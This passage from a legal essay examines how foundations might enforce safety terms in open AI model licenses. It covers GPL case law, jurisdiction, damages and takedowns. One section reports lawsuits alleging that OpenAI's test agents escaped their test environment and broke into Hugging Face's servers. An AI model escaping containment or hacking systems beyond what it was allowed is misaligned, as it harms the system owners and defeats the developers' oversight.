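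In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Software Freedom Conservancy denies ever claiming that a television must keep working properly after its owner installs modified software. It does maintain that buyers are owed the scripts used to install the software. Judge Leal had some reason to think it wanted more, since she quotes a written answer in which the Conservancy asked for files that someone could install on the same device with "all features of the original program" intact. The ruling shows private enforcers that a court may refuse to read an unwritten duty into a license, even if the duty fits the license's purpose. Leal pointed out that the drafters could have stated the duty explicitly.

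Leal ruled on the Conservancy's own motion on February 17, 2026, and sent the case to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* describes two theories that remain open. The first is that any buyer may demand the source code as a beneficiary of the GPL. This theory depends partly on disputed evidence about what the license was meant to do. The second is that Vizio made a direct promise in its menu and a Conservancy employee accepted it through customer support. The parties disagree about when this happened and who made the request. If the Conservancy won only on the second theory, the case would settle little about the rights of third-party beneficiaries.

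The trial has moved several times. It was due to start on January 12, 2026. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that Leal took it off her calendar four days earlier, about an hour before a preparatory hearing, because another jury trial in her court had overrun. According to Torque News, the Software Freedom Conservancy's website later gave the dates as August 10 to 19, 2026. On December 4, 2026, the Conservancy's case page listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", so the August trial seems not to have gone ahead. There is no known verdict.

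A victory for the Conservancy would not bind other courts unless an appeals court endorsed it. Its reasoning would also fit some AI license terms much better than others. The GPL entitles recipients to something specific, the source code, and the Conservancy is a recipient. The nearest equivalent in Meta's use policy is the duty to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system. A foundation that bought a product containing Llama could argue, as the Conservancy does, that the duty exists for the benefit of users like itself, but it could not argue this about a ban on helping to build weapons.

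### Writing the foundation into the license

A license for a new model does not need to leave any of this to inference. The hypothetical license already makes deployers pay the foundation $1 million per breach, which is good evidence that the foundation is meant to benefit, at least from that term. It could go further with a clause such as this one:

> The deployer makes every promise in this license to the Foundation as well as to the licensor. The Foundation may enforce these promises in its own name. The licensor may not waive them without the Foundation's written consent. Anyone who passes on the model must obtain the same promises from each recipient, for the benefit of the Foundation.

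The first sentence makes the foundation a party, so it wouldn't normally need to meet the *Goonewardene* test. If a court decided the foundation was not a true party, perhaps because it had signed nothing or given the deployer nothing, the second sentence would support a claim as a beneficiary.

The ban on waivers protects the foundation from the licensor. Under California's Civil Code, a beneficiary can enforce a contract only until the parties rescind it. Without the ban, a developer might forgive a large customer's breach and leave the foundation with nothing to enforce. Moonshot and Cursor seem to have settled their disagreement over credit privately in the same way.

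The last sentence helps with Deployer C. If C made a promise, it was to the person who modified the model, not to the original licensor. The added sentence would mean that C's own contract names the foundation. But it has no effect if the person who modified the model left the terms out, and it does not bind Deployer B, which never accepted any terms.

English law makes drafting simpler. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and the contract does not show that the parties intended otherwise. Neither route requires proof of a motivating purpose. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet. A developer could therefore release a model now, name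 "the foundation that the licensor designates for this purpose" in the licence, and set up the foundation a year later.

The Act also limits the parties' power to cancel or change the outsider's rights once the outsider has told the deployer that it accepts the term, or has relied on the term in a way the deployer knew about or should have foreseen. The contract can override this protection, so a foundation should check that it does not. A deployer can generally raise any defense against the foundation that it could have raised against the licensor.

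### People whom a model harms

The person with the best moral claim to enforce a safety term is often the person harmed when someone breaches it, such as a woman whose harasser used a model to make fake sexual images of her. Mitchell could not tell from Open RAIL-M whether such a victim could sue. In California, she probably could not sue under most existing licenses.

A harassment victim would certainly have benefited if the harasser had obeyed the license, but it is harder to show that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of both parties. The developer may have banned harassment mainly to protect its reputation, and the harasser presumably accepted the terms just to get the model. The GPL at least specifies what distributors owe to recipients, while a list of forbidden uses usually specifies only what deployers must not do.

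The third part of the test is another obstacle. A model might affect millions of people, and few companies that accept a free license would expect all of them to be able to sue under it. A court might also note, as in *Goonewardene*, that victims have other claims. The woman can sue her harasser for invading her privacy, whether or not the harasser accepted a license.

A licensor could name victims as beneficiaries, as Mitchell suggested. In England, "any person depicted without consent" might be a sufficient description. Naming victims would be most valuable where the license forbids something that the law allows, because they would otherwise have no claim. But it would expose deployers to lawsuits from an unlimited number of strangers, and companies alarmed by this could choose a model under the MIT license instead. A deployer could much more easily accept a single foundation as the named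 beneficiary. The foundation could then take complaints from the public, although it would decide which ones to pursue.

### A nonprofit sues OpenAI without a license

A private group can also sue under a law that applies to everyone. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over an attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part, as reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

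LASST had no contract with OpenAI and no copyright to assert. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices, and alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime statute. It also cites a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST seeks an injunction against further unauthorized access, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction might push the whole industry to change how it develops models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

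Hugging Face, whose servers the agents attacked, is not a party to LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports Whitmer's explanation that LASST sued because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing. Developers have been just as reluctant to sue over their licenses.

LASST still has to show that the attack injured LASST itself. Horvitz & Levy explain that a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack, and gave three such briefings.

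This theory comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it considered harmful to doctors and patients. Two lower courts held that this was not an injury, but the California Supreme Court disagreed and let the case continue. At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) quotes the rule that an organization has standing if it spends money to counter unfair competition that threatens its "bona fide, preexisting mission". Latham & Watkins' *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law* notes that the mission can't be a pretext for suing, and that the cost of preparing or bringing the lawsuit doesn't count.

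LASST's theory is plausible, but OpenAI could use both limits against it. The doctors' association existed to serve its members, whereas LASST is a legal advocacy group. OpenAI could therefore argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work, or that the briefings were groundwork for the lawsuit. Much will depend on what LASST's staff would otherwise have been doing and whether it kept good records.

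OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the attack was a serious incident. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on LASST's standing or anything else in the case.

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI in the same court. He brought claims for public nuisance and under the same Unfair Competition Law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). That law lets the Attorney General sue on behalf of the public without having lost anything, so Bonta did not need to count diverted staff hours. He also wants financial penalties, according to Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026). The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's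 spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

A foundation could copy LASST's approach against deployers who never accepted a license, including Deployer B. It would need a genuine mission that predates the dispute, and it would have to spend resources on countering the harm itself. The approach works best where the deployer has broken a statute, because California courts have generally held that a breach of contract is not by itself an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. A foundation could use it against a deployer whose model hacks into other people's computers, but probably not against one that only drops the safeguards or fails to report an incident, unless another law requires the safeguards or the report.

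## Which courts can reach a deployer, and what can they order?

A foundation with the right to sue still needs a court that can make the deployer obey. That is fairly easy with Deployers A and B, which are US companies, and much harder with Deployer C, the foreign one. A case that crosses a border has three steps:

1. A court must have power over the defendant, which US lawyers call personal jurisdiction.
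2. That court must decide which country's law governs the dispute.
3. If the defendant ignores the judgment, a court in a place where it keeps money, staff or computers must be willing to enforce it.

In the US, a plaintiff can sue a company over almost anything in the state where it is headquartered or incorporated. In any other state, the claim must relate to something the company deliberately did in that state or aimed at it. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at Atlanta's airport seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way to Nevada. They sued him in Nevada, but the Supreme Court held that Nevada's courts had no power over him, because his only link to the state was that the gamblers felt the loss there. Likewise, having an office in California would not be enough to let a foundation sue Deployer C there.

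Copyright claims are a little easier to bring against foreign companies than contract claims are. If no single state could hear the copyright case, federal procedure lets a court consider the company's dealings with the whole country when deciding whether it has jurisdiction. This rule doesn't apply to contract claims under state law.

Deployer D is anonymous. US plaintiffs sometimes sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to order an internet company to reveal who was behind an account. That might identify someone who uploaded a model without its safeguards to a public site, but D's private use may leave no records that identify D.

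### Choosing a court and a law in advance

A forum clause names the court that will hear disputes, and anyone who accepts the clause usually also accepts that court's power over them. Meta's Llama 4 license gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction and applies California law. US courts often enforce such clauses, even in standard forms. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause on a Washington State passenger's cruise ticket that required all disputes to be heard in Florida.

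A governing-law clause determines which contract law applies. The choice can matter because English law makes it easier for a named foundation to sue and is more permissive about fixed payments for a breach. The clause can't determine which copyright law applies, because that generally depends on where the copying happened.

Chinese developers' licenses differ on which law governs and where disputes are heard. Kuaishou's *Model License Agreement* (2024), for an image generator, specifies mainland Chinese law and the court of the licensor's home district. MiniMax specifies Singapore law and arbitration in Singapore. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 specifies neither the law nor the forum, so a judge would have to determine both.

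These clauses are contract terms, so they don't bind Deployer B, which never accepted the license. The licensor would have to show some other reason why a court has power over B. That is easy to show if B has its headquarters in the US, but a foreign company that got the weights from a foreign mirror might have no relevant link to California.

### A Chinese licensor and an American deployer

Suppose a cloud company in California earns $50 million a year, sells access to Kimi K3, and refuses to sign the separate agreement that Moonshot requires of hosts that size. Moonshot could sue in California, where the court would have power over the company, and collect any money it won from the company's local bank accounts. Winning would be harder, because US copyright may not cover the weights and the company may deny that it accepted the license.

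Moonshot might prefer to sue in China. Since January 2024, China's Civil Procedure Law has let courts hear cases against foreign defendants who have any "appropriate connection" to China (Wang 2026, *Foreign Judgments in U.S. Courts*). A Chinese judge could plausibly find such a connection in the commercial use of a Chinese company's model.

The licensor would then need a California court to recognize the judgment. State law governs recognition, and most states presume that a foreign money judgment is valid. However, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, US courts apply US constitutional standards to decide whether the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant. A deployer could object that downloading Chinese weights from an American website created little connection to Beijing. A signed clause like Kuaishou's would largely remove this objection.

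Wang found 65 US cases between January 2013 and June 2023 that involved a Chinese judgment, including 50 in which someone was trying to collect. Courts never ruled on the merits of most of these requests, often because the creditor couldn't deliver the court papers or the debtor went bankrupt, but they generally granted the ones they did decide. In 2021 a New York trial judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment because of doubts about the fairness of China's courts in general, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022. This record is encouraging for Moonshot, but the typical case concerned an unpaid loan or a broken investment agreement between Chinese citizens, not a license that the defendant might never have accepted.

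The state laws on foreign judgments cover only money judgments. US courts also regularly recognize other orders, such as an order to stop offering a model, but as a courtesy between legal systems. The same laws exclude fines and penalties, but a fixed payment for each breach does not necessarily count as one. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a French court had ordered a San Francisco publisher to pay a set sum each time he infringed the copyright in photographs of Picasso's works, and the total came to €2 million. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not a fine or penalty under California's law, because the award protected a private right and the money went to the rights holder.

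### An American licensor and a Chinese deployer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou accepts Meta's license, strips the safeguards from Llama and sells the result. Meta can sue in California because the company agreed to that in the license. Meta must first deliver the court papers, and China does not accept service by mail from abroad. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), the California Supreme Court let businesses agree in advance to delivery by courier instead. But a Chinese court might later refuse to enforce the judgment because the papers were delivered that way. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) lists improper summons among five grounds for refusal. The others are a lack of jurisdiction under Chinese law, fraud, an earlier decision on the same dispute, and a violation of China's fundamental legal principles.

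China has no treaty with the US on court judgments, so whether a Chinese court will enforce an American judgment depends on reciprocity, meaning that each country enforces the other's judgments. *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium on Foreign-Related Commercial* (Gan 2022) traces the history from a 1994 case in which China's Supreme People's Court refused to enforce a Japanese judgment because Japan had never enforced a Chinese one. Chinese courts later refused American, British and German judgments for the same reason. Since January 2022, the Supreme People's Court's guidance has accepted reciprocity if the other country's law would allow a Chinese judgment to be enforced, even if nobody has tried to enforce one there.

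Chinese courts have also become more willing to enforce US judgments. Wang dates the first enforcement to 2017. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) describes a much larger case. A court in Wuxi enforced a California judgment that it had rejected in 2017 because the judgment was not yet final. The court refused to reopen the facts and held that a difference between the two countries' rules was not in itself a reason to refuse enforcement. ip fray calls this the first US judgment that China enforced on the basis of reciprocity, which conflicts with Wang's date.

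It is hard to tell how common such rulings are. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* cites a count of 32 foreign judgments that Chinese courts recognized from 2016 to 2025, up from two in the decade before. The law firm JTN (2026) reports an official figure of 972 for 2025 alone. The official figure probably includes foreign divorces, which Chinese courts recognize without requiring reciprocity, so the smaller count is likely the better guide to commercial cases.

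The 2022 guidance expressly excludes judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition. A contract judgment against the Hangzhou company would have a clear route to enforcement in China, but a copyright judgment would not. The licensor would lose the only claim that could reach a company that never accepted the license. The guidance also lets Chinese courts refuse to enforce any part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss.

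Meta could instead try suing in Hangzhou, where the deployer has its assets. But Meta's license gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, and the deployer could use that clause to ask a Chinese judge to dismiss the case. A foundation would do better with a clause that lets it sue either in a named court or wherever a deployer is based.

### The Hague conventions

Two treaties from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organization, are meant to make court judgments easier to enforce abroad. HCCH summarizes the 2005 Choice of Court Convention in three rules: the court the parties chose must hear the case, other courts must decline it, and other member countries must enforce the judgment. The 2019 Judgments Convention doesn't require an exclusive forum clause and covers, for example, judgments from the defendant's home country and some contract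 judgments from the country where the defendant should have performed.

The table uses HCCH's membership lists for the *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements* (updated November 2025) and for the *Convention of 2 July 2019* on foreign judgments (updated May 2025). News from HCCH (2026) up to August 2026 mentions no ratification of the 2019 convention by the United States or China.

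| | 2005 convention | 2019 convention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 2009, not ratified | Signed in 2022, not ratified |
| China | Signed in 2017, not ratified | Not signed |
| European Union | In force since October 2015 | In force since September 2023, except in Denmark |
| United Kingdom | In force | In force since July 2025 |

The treaties would therefore help a foundation that sued in London and wanted to collect in Germany, but neither helps with a dispute between an American and a Chinese company, or with an American judgment in Europe.

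The *2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2005), requires a written or otherwise documented agreement and excludes consumers, so it would not cover a hobbyist. It covers copyright disputes, and its definition of a judgment includes final orders to do or stop something, but not temporary ones. The 2019 convention excludes intellectual property altogether. Under both treaties, a court may refuse to enforce damages to the extent that they don't compensate for actual loss. A German court could therefore sharply reduce a $1 million award if the breach had cost the foundation only $30,000.

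### Does arbitration travel better?

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to obey. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the US, China, the UK and every EU member, must enforce foreign arbitrators' awards unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. A US licensor that wins in arbitration can therefore rely on a treaty that binds China, which it could not do if it won in court. JTN reports that Chinese courts recognized and enforced 108 foreign awards in 2025. MiniMax's choice of Singapore therefore seems sensible for a Chinese developer with customers worldwide.

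A foundation could use such a clause too, even if it did not sign the license. In *GE Energy v. Outokumpu* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that the New York Convention does not stop courts from applying domestic rules that let nonsignatories enforce an arbitration agreement. Naming the foundation in the clause would be safer than relying on those rules.

But the treaty requires a written agreement to arbitrate, so arbitration is no use against Deployer B. Netscape lost its case about the free download program over this kind of clause. An arbitrator also has no power over a hosting site or a mirror that isn't a party. Because arbitration is usually private and sets no binding precedent, a foundation could win many cases without settling whether licenses for model weights are enforceable.

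### How much can a court award for a free model?

Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A court can use an unpaid license fee to measure that loss, as in *Artifex*. Moonshot could therefore value a host's refusal to sign far more easily than a safety-minded developer could value the harm from an unreported incident. If the licensor can't prove any loss, California courts can still award a token sum, such as one dollar, to recognize the breach.

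US copyright law is more generous, if it applies. An owner can claim its own losses plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, regardless of the number of copies or breaches. If a company sold 10,000 customers access to one model with its safeguards removed, it would owe at most $150,000 in statutory damages, and perhaps the owner's legal fees. A business that earns $20 million a month could treat that as a minor expense.

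To get statutory damages, the owner must also register the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement begins or within three months of first publication, even if the work is foreign. If the Office refuses to register the weights because nobody wrote them, the developer can't get statutory damages or legal fees. Vendrov and Kozak were encouraged by the "significant damages" that companies have paid for breaking the GPL, but the GPL usually covers code that people wrote, and the copyright in that code is much more secure.

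### Orders to stop, act or delete

An injunction is often worth more to a safety enforcer than money. US courts used to grant injunctions almost automatically to owners of intellectual property who had won their case. The Supreme Court ended this for patents in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a dispute over a patent on online selling, and courts have since applied the same test to copyright. The plaintiff must show that:

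1. it has suffered an injury that can't be undone;
2. money would not be an adequate remedy;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favors an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

A plaintiff suing over safety would do well on the last point if the model really is dangerous. The plaintiff could also argue that money is inadequate, because damages for a free model are hard to calculate. Injury is the difficult part, because the plaintiff must show its own injury, not that of the people the model harmed. Jacobsen had a valid copyright, but after he won his appeal, the trial judge denied him a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had offered no evidence of actual harm.

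Specific performance is a court order to carry out a contractual promise. It would suit a duty to hand over test results or report an incident, because a judge can easily tell whether the deployer has complied. Courts are much less willing to supervise an open-ended duty such as maintaining good safeguards for years.

Termination is the only remedy a licensor can use without going to court. If copyright covers the weights, making new copies after termination is infringement. If it doesn't, the duty to delete the model under Meta's license is just a contractual promise that Meta would have to sue to enforce. Moonshot's K3 license has no termination clause, so Moonshot would first have to persuade a court that a breach ends the permission.

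None of these remedies recalls copies that other people already have. A US injunction binds the defendant, its agents, and people who know about the order and help the defendant break it. In a copyright case, a court can also order the destruction of infringing copies, but in practice this means copies the defendant holds. Suppose Deployer C publishes a version of the model without safeguards, and 5,000 people download it before a judge tells C to take it down. Even if C obeys, the 5,000 copies will still work. The foundation would have to identify each downloader, find a court with power over that person, and bring a new case.

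### Would a $1 million payment survive?

Schmit and Wagner want their enforcement body to fine offenders, but a private body has no power to fine anyone who hasn't agreed to pay. Sports leagues can fine their clubs because the clubs accepted the league's rules when they joined. A foundation could likewise put a payment into the license, but if the deployer refused to pay, a court would decide whether the foundation was entitled to the money. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the payment is an advance estimate of harm, but not if it is a punishment.

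Under the hypothetical license, a deployer owes $1 million for every breach. Section 1671(b) of the California Civil Code, which covers most business contracts, makes a fixed sum valid unless the party resisting it, here the deployer, proves that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. However, the California Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that a sum is a penalty if it bears no reasonable relationship to the range of actual damages the parties could have anticipated. The court refused to let a lender charge borrowers six months' extra interest for making a late payment.

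The $1 million clause would probably fail this test. The licensor can expect to lose almost nothing, and the foundation only what it spends on investigating. The harm to the public could be enormous, but it isn't the foundation's loss. The clause also sets the same amount for a missing license file as for helping someone build a weapon, which makes it look like a threat rather than an estimate of loss. No court is known to have ruled on such a clause in a license for model weights.

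A more careful drafter could base the payments on the foundation's likely costs. For example, a hypothetical license might set $5,000 for a missing notice, $60,000 for an unreported incident that the foundation has to investigate itself, and $200,000 for releasing a modified model that it has to test and warn others about. A California court would be much more likely to accept these sums, but they would be too small to deter a large company.

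English law gives parties more room to set the consequences of a breach in advance. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), the seller of an advertising business broke a promise not to compete with the buyer and, under the contract, stood to lose as much as $44 million of the sale price. The UK Supreme Court upheld the clause. It held that a term is a penalty only if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that this interest can go beyond compensation.

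A second appeal, decided in the same judgment, is closer to an AI license. Barry Beavis overstayed the two-hour limit in a shopping center's free car park by almost an hour. ParkingEye, the company that ran the car park, demanded £85, as its signs had warned. The company had lost nothing, but the court made him pay because ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers. ParkingEye also relied on these charges for its income, which would carry its own dangers for a foundation.

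An AI foundation could likewise argue that its model is free, its terms were visible, and it has a legitimate interest in safe use. But the judges noted that £85 was in line with what other car parks and local authorities charged. A flat $1 million for any breach would be hard to defend even in an English court. A court might uphold the same sum if the license limited it to large companies that knowingly release a model without its safeguards against biological weapons.

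The foundation could therefore choose English law and English courts for its license. This would improve its chance of winning, but courts in the EU and China could still refuse to enforce the part of an award that exceeds actual loss.

A drafter might also try to avoid the penalty rule by writing the license to let deployers remove the safeguards if they pay the $1 million. English courts apply the rule only to payments that follow a breach, and under this license there would be no breach. But the foundation would then be selling permission to do what it exists to prevent.

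### Asking the host instead

A takedown request is much cheaper than a lawsuit. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law behind Meta's notices over the leaked Llama weights, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids paying damages for its users' infringement. Sites therefore tend to remove material before checking whether the claim is sound. The sender need not own the copyright, as long as the owner has authorized the notice, so a foundation that lacks standing to sue for infringement could still send notices for many developers.

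But whoever uploaded the model can object, and the site may then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. A determined uploader can therefore force the developer to defend its doubtful copyright in court. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that a file is infringing can also owe damages. Because a notice must concern infringement, it could work against a mirror that drops the license terms, but not against a customer who uses a properly licensed copy to write fraudulent emails.

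Hosts can go further under their own rules, which don't depend on copyright. Databricks may immediately suspend a customer's access to Kimi models if it reasonably suspects a violation of its terms, without proving damage or waiting for a court order. Suspension is the closest thing to an off switch for a model that people use through a host, and it works even if the customer lives in a country whose courts wouldn't enforce an American judgment.

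The host decides whether to use it, however. A foundation can send evidence and ask the host to act, but unless the host has promised the licensor that it will, it may prefer to keep a paying customer. The customer can also switch to one of the other K3 providers that Willison counted. If a company rents bare computers from a cloud provider and loads the weights itself, the provider may never learn which model the company is running.

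MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that intermediaries are a good point of control, because people mostly need a platform like Hugging Face to get weights or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and US law can reach all of these. HeAdds that pushing dangerous models underground would make them unattractive to ordinary companies, even if a few people still found copies. This is persuasive for very large models, which few people can run at home. But MacCarthy is defending a government ban, which every US host would have to obey, whereas a foundation would have to persuade the hosts one at a time. Offshore hosts are a gap in both schemes. MacCarthy would address it through an agreement with China, which a private foundation has no authority to make.

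## What have open-source foundations achieved by enforcing licenses?

Open-source groups have enforced software licenses since the 1990s, and their record is the best evidence of what an AI foundation could achieve. They have obtained source code from many companies, usually in private and without suing. Enforcers have also lost cases, waited more than a decade for a judgment, and taken no action on many reported violations.

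### From a complaint to a lawsuit

Bradley Kühn has enforced the GPL since 1999, first at the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the license, and then at the Software Freedom Conservancy, the group now suing Vizio. Edge (2014), in *Collaborative GPL enforcement*, summarizes a talk in which Kühn described the usual procedure:

1. Someone who bought a device, such as a router or a television, reports that it contains GPL software but came without usable source code. The Conservancy was getting such a report at least once a week.
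2. Staff check whether the report is right.
3. They send the company a formal letter. It tells the company to stop, although the Conservancy would rather see it comply and carry on using the software.
4. The company sends some source code, and staff try to build the program from it. This almost never works at first, so they explain what is missing and ask again. The median case took five to seven rounds, and the longest took 23.
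5. Once the code works, the company tells its customers about it, pays for the staff's time and regains permission to distribute the software.

The company needs that permission because under version 2 of the GPL it loses the right to distribute a program as soon as it breaks the terms. Kühn (2012) writes in *Some Thoughts on Conservancy's GPL Enforcement* that the Conservancy also asks for a named compliance officer and checks every open-source license in the product, so that the company won't face a series of separate complaints.

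Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy's Copyleft Compliance Projects* reports hundreds of actions without litigation and lawsuits against more than a dozen defendants. This count is more useful than Kühn's statement that "99.999%" of matters end without a lawsuit, which must be a figure of speech because it would literally mean one suit for every 100,000 matters.

Some German lawyers favor a tougher first approach to license violators. In Brown (2016), *Enforcement and compliance for the GPL and similar licenses*, the Berlin lawyer Miriam Ballhausen says that companies tended to ignore friendly letters, and that courts often found such letters too unclear if the dispute went to trial.

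### Cisco and the router that became OpenWrt

In June 2003, the public learned that a popular wireless router, the Linksys WRT54G, contained Linux and BusyBox, a set of small utilities for such devices. Linksys, which Cisco had just bought, had neither provided the source code nor offered to. The FSF assembled a coalition of copyright holders, and by early 2004 Linksys had released almost all the source code it was required to.

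Volunteers used that release to start OpenWrt, free replacement software for routers. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *The Strategic GPL Enforcement Initiative*, developers have since adapted OpenWrt to almost every major wireless router. Owners install it to improve performance, protect their privacy or keep an old router in service. One negotiation therefore led to software that people who had never heard of the dispute were still using more than 15 years later. However, the Conservancy admits that such projects are "exceedingly rare".

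Cisco's compliance problems continued after the 2004 release. *The FSF raises the stakes for Cisco* (Corbet, 2008) describes a cycle in which a new Linksys product came out without source code, the copyright holders negotiated a release, and the next product had the same problem. Corbet thought the cause was probably negligence. Manufacturers in East Asia made the hardware and supplied the software, and Cisco may not have known what the software contained.

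On December 11, 2008, after about five years of talks, the FSF sued Cisco for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. It was the foundation's first lawsuit in 15 years of enforcement, and it concerned only programs whose copyright the FSF owned. The parties announced a settlement in May 2009. According to the Software Freedom Law Center's *FSF and Cisco Settle GPL Dispute* (2009), Cisco agreed to appoint a director to supervise compliance at Linksys, report to the FSF periodically, notify earlier customers of their rights, keep the source code online and pay an undisclosed amount.

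The periodic reports resemble what a regulator might demand from a company that has repeatedly broken the rules. Cisco had refused to provide them before the FSF sued, but agreed to five months after the suit began. No judge ruled on the FSF's claims, so later enforcers could use the case as an example but not as a legal precedent.

### Harald Welte in the German courts

Harald Welte, a Linux developer, had taken part in the Linksys negotiations. Companies mostly ignored his letters or negotiated for so long that they no longer sold the product by the time they published the code, according to Linux Today's *Enforcement of the GNU GPL in Germany and Europe*. So Welte began suing in Germany and founded a project called gpl-violations.org.

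In April 2004, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that barred the German arm of Sitecom from distributing a router until it complied with the GPL. Sitecom argued that the license was ineffective under Germany's rules on standard terms. Brown explains that this didn't help because Sitecom had broken the GPL if it was valid, and without a valid license it had no permission to distribute the software and so had infringed copyright anyway.

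The gpl-violations.org news page, *Harald Welte speaking at Black Duck Korea Open Source Conference*, records two later victories. In 2006, D-Link agreed to stop distributing a storage device but refused to pay Welte's expenses, claiming the GPL was not legally binding. Welte sued in March, and in September a Frankfurt court ordered D-Link to pay all but about €300 of what he had spent on the test purchase, technical analysis and lawyers. The court case took only six months, but Welte had been finding violations by D-Link since 2004.

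In the other case, volunteers at a Berlin workshop in May 2012 found that the source code Fantec had published for a media player was outdated and incomplete. A Hamburg court held that Fantec had been negligent in relying on its suppliers' assurances. It ordered the company to pay a penalty and legal costs and to disclose its chain of distribution. The ruling gives companies that resell hardware in Germany a reason to check the software it contains.

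By the time of the D-Link judgment, the project had uncovered and negotiated more than 100 violations in 30 months. It later credited its main investigator, Armijn Hemel, with helping to bring hundreds of products into compliance. Then Welte became busy with other work, and the project went dormant for some years. A foundation with paid staff would depend less on one person's spare time, but it would need a steady income.

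### BusyBox and the companies that nobody sued

The largest US lawsuit concerned BusyBox. In December 2009, the Conservancy and the developer Erik Andersen sued 14 companies, including Best Buy, JVC and Samsung, in federal court in New York. Software Freedom Law Center's *Motion Against Westinghouse Digital Electronics in GPL Compliance Lawsuit* (2010) reports that four of the companies had settled by the following June. The Conservancy says it eventually achieved compliance in all 14 cases. Samsung's source code became the basis of SamyGO, which lets owners modify certain televisions.

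One defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped taking part in the case after transferring its assets in a process similar to bankruptcy, and Judge Shira Scheindlin entered a default judgment against it on July 27, 2010. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010) calls this the first time a US court had permanently barred a GPL violator from distributing noncompliant software. Out-Law News reported that the court tripled damages from $30,000 to $90,000 because the infringement was willful. The court also ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining televisions that contained BusyBox. *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again* (Corbet, 2010) puts the award for legal fees and costs at another $47,865.

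This judgment is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody argued Westinghouse's side. The judgment also didn't end the dispute. According to Courthouse News, a successor company that wasn't a party to the case later put the BusyBox code on its own website, and the plaintiffs had to pursue it too.

The suit probably did more good by prompting other companies to comply than through its result in court. Kühn recalled in a 2021 comment on *It Matters Who Owns Your Copylefted Copyrights* that the Conservancy had hundreds of violation reports before the suit and was working on only 17. By Kühn's account, it chose the defendants carefully, and many companies it had not sued then complied because they didn't want to be next. Kühn is not a neutral source, and there is no independent count of these companies, but the account is plausible. But the effect seems to have worn off. The Conservancy says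 that after the BusyBox lawsuit settled, the industry slowly moved toward breaking the license on purpose.

### A defeat in Hamburg and 13 years in Paris

Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer whom the Conservancy supported, sued VMware in Hamburg for combining Linux code with its proprietary program. The court dismissed the case in 2016 because Hellwig had not identified which lines in VMware's product were his, according to Opensource.com's *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected*. This was a demanding requirement because thousands of people have written parts of Linux. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on February 28, 2019, and neither court decided whether VMware had broken the GPL.

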